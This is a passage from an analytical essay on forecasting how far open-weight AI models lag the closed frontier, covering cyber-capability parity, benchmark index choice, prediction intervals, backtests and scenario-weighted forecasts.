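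Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. If this weakened the model, the measured lag reflects that choice as well as Moonshot's ability.

### Who was right about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's assessment suggests that the wait ended on 28 August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out. AISI's results suggest 4 November, assuming that a model level with Mythos 5 is also at least level with its slightly weaker predecessor. The next table counts each forecast's wait from 7 April and shows how far the forecast was from both dates.

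| Forecast | Period it points to | If GLM-5.3 counts (143 days) | If Kimi K3.1 Pro counts (211 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest Citizen Hacker parity time, 106 days | 22 July 2026 | 37 days too early | 105 days too early |
| Strait, 5 to 7 months | 7 September to 7 November 2026 | 10 days too late | Correct |
| AISI's 2025 lag unchanged, 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 | 40 days too late | Correct |
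| Mollick, 8 to 12 months | 7 December 2026 to 7 April 2027 | 101 days too late | 33 days too late |
| Old speed unchanged, 13 to 17 months | 7 May to 7 September 2027 | 252 days too late | 184 days too late |

Strait's projection was the best. His range contains the November date, misses the August date by only ten days, and spans two months, compared with four for Mollick's. Assuming an unchanged lag worked almost as well, although the resulting range is twice as wide as Strait's.

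The Citizen Hacker figures were wrong in the same way as Doubleword's line. The latest parity time, 106 days, was already too short, and extending the fall from 440 days would have given an even shorter one. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in late July, was still well below the frontier on cyber tests.

The worst assumption was that open-weight models would keep improving at their old speed. Even with a jump of only three months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, that assumption gives 9 to 13 months, which is still too late. Open-weight models must have improved faster after the spring than before it, at least on the skills that these tests measure. AISI was right that its July estimate couldn't show whether this would happen.

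Mollick could still prove right on a stricter test. AISI's December ranges didn't cover exploit development, where Epoch AI found the clearest evidence of a jump by Mythos Preview. On the Cyber ECI, no open-weight model had reached 165 by 23 October, and Mollick's forecast period runs until April 2027. If the first one reaches 165 in January, for example, his forecast will be correct on that index and Strait's will be too early.

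Much of the disagreement about who won therefore comes from ambiguity in the question. "Matching Mythos Preview's cyber skills" can mean an equal score on an index, an equal result on a cyber range, or an expert's judgement that two models are similar, and these gave answers months apart. According to Faisal, AISI has since made a similar forecast, that open-weight models will reach today's closed cyber frontier during 2027. One way to score it would be to record when an open-weight model first completes the range that only the GPT-6 Astra models have solved.

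### What Epoch AI expected for 2025

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the best open models were about a year behind the frontier. It expected the lag to shorten in 2025, largely because Meta was planning a much larger Llama 4 and seemed likely to publish its weights.

A year later, Epoch AI published a three-month average, but it can't show whether the lag shortened, because it uses a different measure and goes back to January 2023.

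Tracking individual closed models, as the 2024 study did, is a fairer test. Here is how long open models took to match GPT-4 and three later leaders on the ECI. The GPT-4 figure is from the October 2025 study, and the later figures use point scores, mostly from Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

| Closed model | Release date | First open-weight model to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | About 14 months |
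| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3, 25 July 2025 | 220 days (7.2 months) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 286 days (9.4 months) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 days (8.4 months) |

The October 2025 study counted statistical ties as matches, so using point scores instead could lengthen the wait for an open model to match GPT-4, but not shorten it. The waits for the three later models average 8.3 months, clearly shorter than 14 months.

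Epoch AI's expectation was therefore right. The no-change forecast in this case missed the average by almost six months, and any forecast between about 3 and 14 months would have been closer. This was partly because GPT-4 was an unusual starting point. A no-change forecast based on one extreme value has the same weakness as a trend line that starts from one.

The backward-looking lag gives a less favourable picture. On 1 January 2025, the best open-weight model on the ECI was DeepSeek-V3, which was 3.6 months behind the frontier. On 31 December, it was DeepSeek-V3.2, which was 8.5 months behind. Measured on those two days, the lag more than doubled in a year when Epoch AI expected it to fall.

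Both results are correct. Much of the improvement probably came before 2025, but the long time open models took to match older models such as GPT-4 hid it. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, several months before Epoch AI's study appeared. The time open models take to match a named model is the better test of this forecast, because it is closer to what the study measured.

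The main reason Epoch AI gave for its forecast turned out to be wrong. Meta published the weights of its first Llama 4 models in April 2025, but none of them set an open-weight record on the ECI. DeepSeek and Alibaba set every such record that year. Anyone judging the forecast by Meta's progress would have abandoned it that spring, even though DeepSeek-R1 had come close to the closed frontier three months earlier.

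## How to put a range on the forecast and write it down

Nobody can score a forecast of "about three months" unless the forecaster has named the index, the date and the matching rule. A bank or ministry also needs to know how wrong the forecast could be. Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a forecaster wants to predict the lag at release of whichever open-weight model is best on 30 June 2027.

### Wording the question

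The choice of index can change the answer more than half a year of progress would. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Willison noted that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to private tests or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 still led with 58, but GPT-6 Astra now had 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. The gap between the best closed and best open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12 because the tests had changed.

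Version 5 also can't support a long series, because Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for it. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, stopped using the index for this reason. Version 5 has also changed since its release. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, and the company may still adjust how results on one of the index's nine tests convert into points.

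The Progress Index is a better choice, because Artificial Analysis designed it to compare models released years apart. These rules would settle the question:

- The scale is Progress Index v1, read on 14 July 2027, using each model's highest-scoring setting. The forecaster saves a copy of the scores that day.
- The open-weight leader is the highest-scoring model whose weights anyone could download by the end of 30 June. If two models tie, the earlier one counts.
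- The match is the first closed model with an equal or higher score that any customer could use. Limited previews don't count.
- The lag is the date of the weights minus the date of the match. If no closed model had reached the score when the weights came out, the forecaster records "zero or less".

The date the scores were read matters because later revisions can change old lags. Llama 3.1 405B's lag fell from 71 days in Epoch AI's October 2025 scores to 33 days in the May 2026 scores because its score shifted by half a point relative to GPT-4o's.

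The rules also need an exception for models that customers can use before the weights are out. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for some weeks before publishing its weights on 4 November, and during that time it was a closed model. The exception is that a model's own hosted version does not count as the closed model it matched. Without it, an open-weight model that beat every other closed model would still appear to lag by the time between its hosted release and the publication of its weights.

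If nobody releases a better open-weight model by 30 June, Kimi K3.1 Pro will still be the leader and the answer will be 64 days, its lag at release, even though the model will be 302 days behind by then. The forecaster should therefore also record the lag on 30 June.

### A range from four lags

Raschka gives four lags at release for models that led the open-weight group: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their mean is 90 days and their standard deviation, s, is about 30. A prediction interval for the next lag is

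mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of lags. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that a few observations give only a rough idea of the true spread. For a 95% interval it is 3.18 with four lags and approaches 1.96 with very many. The square root allows for error in the mean.

The result is 90 ± 106 days, or from −16 to 196. A forecaster who used 1.96 and left out the square root would get 32 to 148 and would wrongly rule out parity. The longer series on the ECI give wide ranges too:

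| Series | Number of lags | Mean | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, July 2024 to November 2026 | 4 | 90 days | 35 to 145 | −16 to 196 |
| ECI, January 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 142 days | 48 to 236 | −18 to 302 |
| ECI, July 2024 to July 2026 | 11 | 120 days | 34 to 205 | −19 to 258 |

The last row adds Llama 3.1 405B (a lag of 33 days), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (91 days), Microsoft's Phi-4 (91 days) and DeepSeek-V3 (105 days), based on Epoch AI's May 2026 scores.

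All three 95% intervals include zero, but the four-lag calculation gives only about a 4% chance of a lag of zero or less.

A cruder check assumes no particular curve. If the next lag is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of old and new lags, it has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the n lags seen so far. With four lags that chance is 40%, so "between 64 and 130 days" is only a 60% interval. With the 23 lags in yaroslavvb's series, which run from 2.2 to 9.8 months, it is about 8%. That series uses a different index, but its longest lag is almost 300 days, far above the 196 days from four lags.

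### Why the lags aren't separate pieces of evidence

The formula treats each lag as an independent draw, but successive lags are tied together. A new open-weight record has a higher score than the last one, so its first closed match can't be older. This puts a ceiling on the next lag:

next lag ≤ last lag + days between the two releases.

The lag reaches the ceiling when both models have the same first match. That happened twice on the ECI, once with DeepSeek-R1 and its May 2025 update and once with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-R1 and its update both matched o1, so the lag rose from 34 days to 162 because 128 days had passed. The seven lags since January 2025 therefore depend on only five closed models.

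Keeping one lag for each closed model doesn't solve the problem, because the interval depends on which lag is kept. The 95% interval is −48 to 289 days with the earlier lag from each pair, but 70 to 274 days with the later one, which excludes a lag of zero.

The ceiling is useful for the June forecast, though. The first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 1 September 2026, so a better open-weight model can't be more than 302 days behind if it comes out by 30 June, or 181 days if it comes out on 1 March. The upper end of the four-lag interval, 196 days, is therefore impossible until the middle of March. None of this holds if Artificial Analysis revises the scores. The ceiling also rises with the forecast horizon, reaching 486 days for a forecast to the end of 2027. Epoch AI found that the lag between Chinese and American models had been as long as 14 months, so a longer forecast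 should allow for a lag of similar length.

### Dropping a point and moving the start

With so few lags, each one has a large effect on the range. Removing them in turn from the Progress Index series gives these results:

| Lag removed | Mean | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 35 to 145 | −16 to 196 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (71) | 96 days | 24 to 168 | −68 to 260 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (130) | 77 days | 41 to 112 | −4 to 157 |
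| Kimi K3 (95) | 88 days | 9 to 167 | −92 to 268 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (64) | 99 days | 34 to 163 | −49 to 246 |

The mean moves by at most 13 days, but the width of the 80% interval ranges from 71 to 158 days. Removing DeepSeek-R1 makes the forecast look much more certain, and a forecaster could easily find a reason to remove it, such as that it was the first open-weight copy of a new method.

Removing Llama 3.1 405B is the same as starting the series in January 2025. If the series starts in July 2026, only the lags of 95 and 64 days are left, and the 95% interval runs from −262 to 421 days because two lags provide almost no information about how much lags vary.

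On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 has the shortest lag since January 2025 instead of the longest. Starting with its May update raises the mean lag from 142 days to 160 and narrows the 95% interval from [−18, 302] to [43, 277]. One model therefore determines whether the interval includes parity. Anyone who picks the starting date after seeing the lags can get either answer, and the formula doesn't account for that choice. The best protection is to set the start by a rule, such as the first release for which the index has scores, and to publish the result for at least one other start.

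### Testing the method on old lags

Another way to judge a range is to backtest it, which means making forecasts from early data and checking them against later data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods of predicting benchmark scores. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

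The best method tested used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert ability into a benchmark score. Its typical error for frontier models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date and 19.7 for the worst method, which started from training compute.

They then used a similar method to predict that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-Bench Verified by January 2026. CAISI later measured 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The eight-point miss is roughly in line with the backtest, although CAISI's scores on this test tend to be low.

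An error of that size is small for a score but becomes large when converted into a lag. If closed models gain three points a month on a benchmark, an 8.2-point error in the open-weight score shifts the lag by 2.7 months, which is almost as much as the lag on the Progress Index. This is a reason to forecast the lag directly, unless the errors for the two frontiers mostly cancel.

The same kind of test works on the seven ECI lags. Starting with the third, a forecaster predicts each lag using only the ones before it:

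| Rule | Average error over five forecasts |
|---|---|
| Average of all earlier lags | 38 days |
| No change from the latest lag | 55 days |
| Straight line fitted to all earlier lags | 81 days |

The average did best, which supports centring the June forecast on the mean lag of 90 days rather than the latest lag of 64. All five lags also fell inside the 80% intervals calculated beforehand, but this is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough, because intervals that caught only 70% of lags would still contain all five about one time in six. The test also uses today's scores, which nobody had in 2025.

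### Adding scenarios

The interval describes a world in which the next lag resembles the last few. To allow for other possibilities, the forecaster can give each a weight and combine them. The weights in this table are illustrative:

| Scenario up to 30 June 2027 | Weight | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 70% | The t-distribution around 90 days, without the part below zero |
| Closed developers find a new method that others are slow to copy | 15% | Anywhere from 120 to 300 days, all equally likely |
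| No better open-weight model comes out | 5% | 64 days |
| An open-weight model leads when its weights come out | 10% | Zero or less |

Continuation gets most of the weight because lags have scattered around a fairly stable average, and Doubleword found the same across 18 benchmarks.

DeepSeek-R1 is an optimistic guide to how quickly open models will catch up after a new method appears, because Interconnects describes DeepSeek as "extremely quick to pivot to reasoning models", faster than many American companies. The next three ECI records were 162, 100 and 229 days behind the frontier, which is closer to a slower response. The range stops at 300 days because of the ceiling.

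The 5% chance that no better model appears starts from the average of 92 days between ECI records. If records came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 207 days from 5 December to 30 June would be about 11%. The actual intervals have been more regular, so a lower figure seems reasonable. It shouldn't be much lower, since funding trouble or a change in Chinese export rules could stop releases.

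Combining the four scenarios gives this distribution:

| Lag at release | Probability |
|---|---|
| Zero or less | 10% |
| 1 to 60 days | 13% |
| 61 to 120 days | 46% |
| 121 to 180 days | 18% |
| 181 to 240 days | 7% |
| More than 240 days | 6% |

The median is 92 days, almost the same as the simple mean. The 80% range is much wider, from zero to about 200 days instead of 35 to 145. Changing the scenario weights mostly affects the ends of the range. If the new-method scenario gets 30% and continuation 55%, the median rises by only 12 days, but the top of the 80% range rises from about 200 days to 243. So two forecasters who agree on a median of about three months may still disagree a good deal about the chance of a six-month lag.

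### FutureSearch's forecast of an open-weight leader

The 10% probability of an open-weight lead is the hardest to justify from past lags, because no released open-weight model has led a broad index outright. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, considered a related question in mid-2026 and gave a 13% chance that an open-weight model would top a major combined leaderboard on at least a quarter of the days in 2027. It put the chance of a temporary lead at 35–45%.

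Together, these numbers imply that an open-weight model that takes the lead has about a one-in-three chance of holding it for the required total of 91 days. This is plausible, given that FutureSearch cites a median of about seven weeks in the lead for frontier models. With that median, if the chance of losing the lead is the same every day, about 28% of leads last 91 days, and a second spell in the lead could add to a model's total.

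The 35–45% covers all of 2027. Spread evenly over the year, it gives about 19–26% for the first half. That is still about twice the 10% in the scenario table and more than five times the 4% from the four lags alone.

The June question's conditions are harder to meet. The model that leads the open-weight group on 30 June must have beaten every closed model on the day its weights came out. If an open-weight model leads in February and a better one comes out in May, only the May release counts. The question also uses one index, while FutureSearch considers several leaderboards.

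Evidence since FutureSearch's forecast is mixed. The best open-weight model in that forecast was GLM-5.2, nine points behind the leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came within three points on the old Intelligence Index, but it was 12 points behind on version 5 and lagged by 64 days on the Progress Index. A probability anywhere from 5% to 20% seems defensible for the June question. Moving ten more percentage points from continuation to an open-weight lead would lower the median only to 84 days. The choice of probability therefore hardly affects the central estimate, but it matters a great deal to anyone whose plans depend on closed models staying ahead.

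The written forecast could read: "On 5 December 2026, the median for the lag at release is 92 days, with an 80% range of 0 to 200 days and a 10% chance of zero or less." The forecaster should attach the settlement rules, the four lags and the scenario weights. For the lag on 30 June, the median should be at least six weeks longer, because the leading model will probably have been out for a while.

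### When to revise

Deciding in advance what would change the forecast makes it harder to explain away bad news later. The simplest revision follows the release of a better open-weight model. Its lag is then known, and it will be the final answer unless another record comes out by 30 June. With d days left, the chance that none does is about

e^(−d/92).

If a model comes out on 1 April with a lag of 150 days, the forecaster should put about 38% on exactly 150 days and spread the rest over the lags that a later record might have. For the same model on 1 June, the probability on 150 days would be 73%.

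Other events call for changes in the weights. The sizes are again illustrative:

| Sign | Revision |
|---|---|
| No better open-weight model by 1 April | Raise "no better model" from 5% to as much as 38% |
| A closed release jumps ahead on one kind of task, and no open-weight model follows within three months | Move 15 points from continuation to the new-method scenario |
| An open-weight developer offers a model that beats every closed one on the Progress Index and promises the weights within weeks | Raise the chance of an open-weight lead from 10% to about 50% |
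| China introduces a 60-day review of open releases | Move the centre of the continuation scenario from 90 days towards 150 |
| Artificial Analysis revises old scores | Recalculate every lag, then leave the weights alone |

The third revision stops at 50% because a closed developer may release a better model before the weights come out, or another open-weight model may take the lead by June.

If no new record is set by 1 April, the first revision lowers the median lag at release from 92 days to 64, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is then more likely to remain the record holder. On that day, though, the model will be 212 days behind the closed frontier, and its lag will still be growing. A reader who saw only the median would think open-weight models were catching up.
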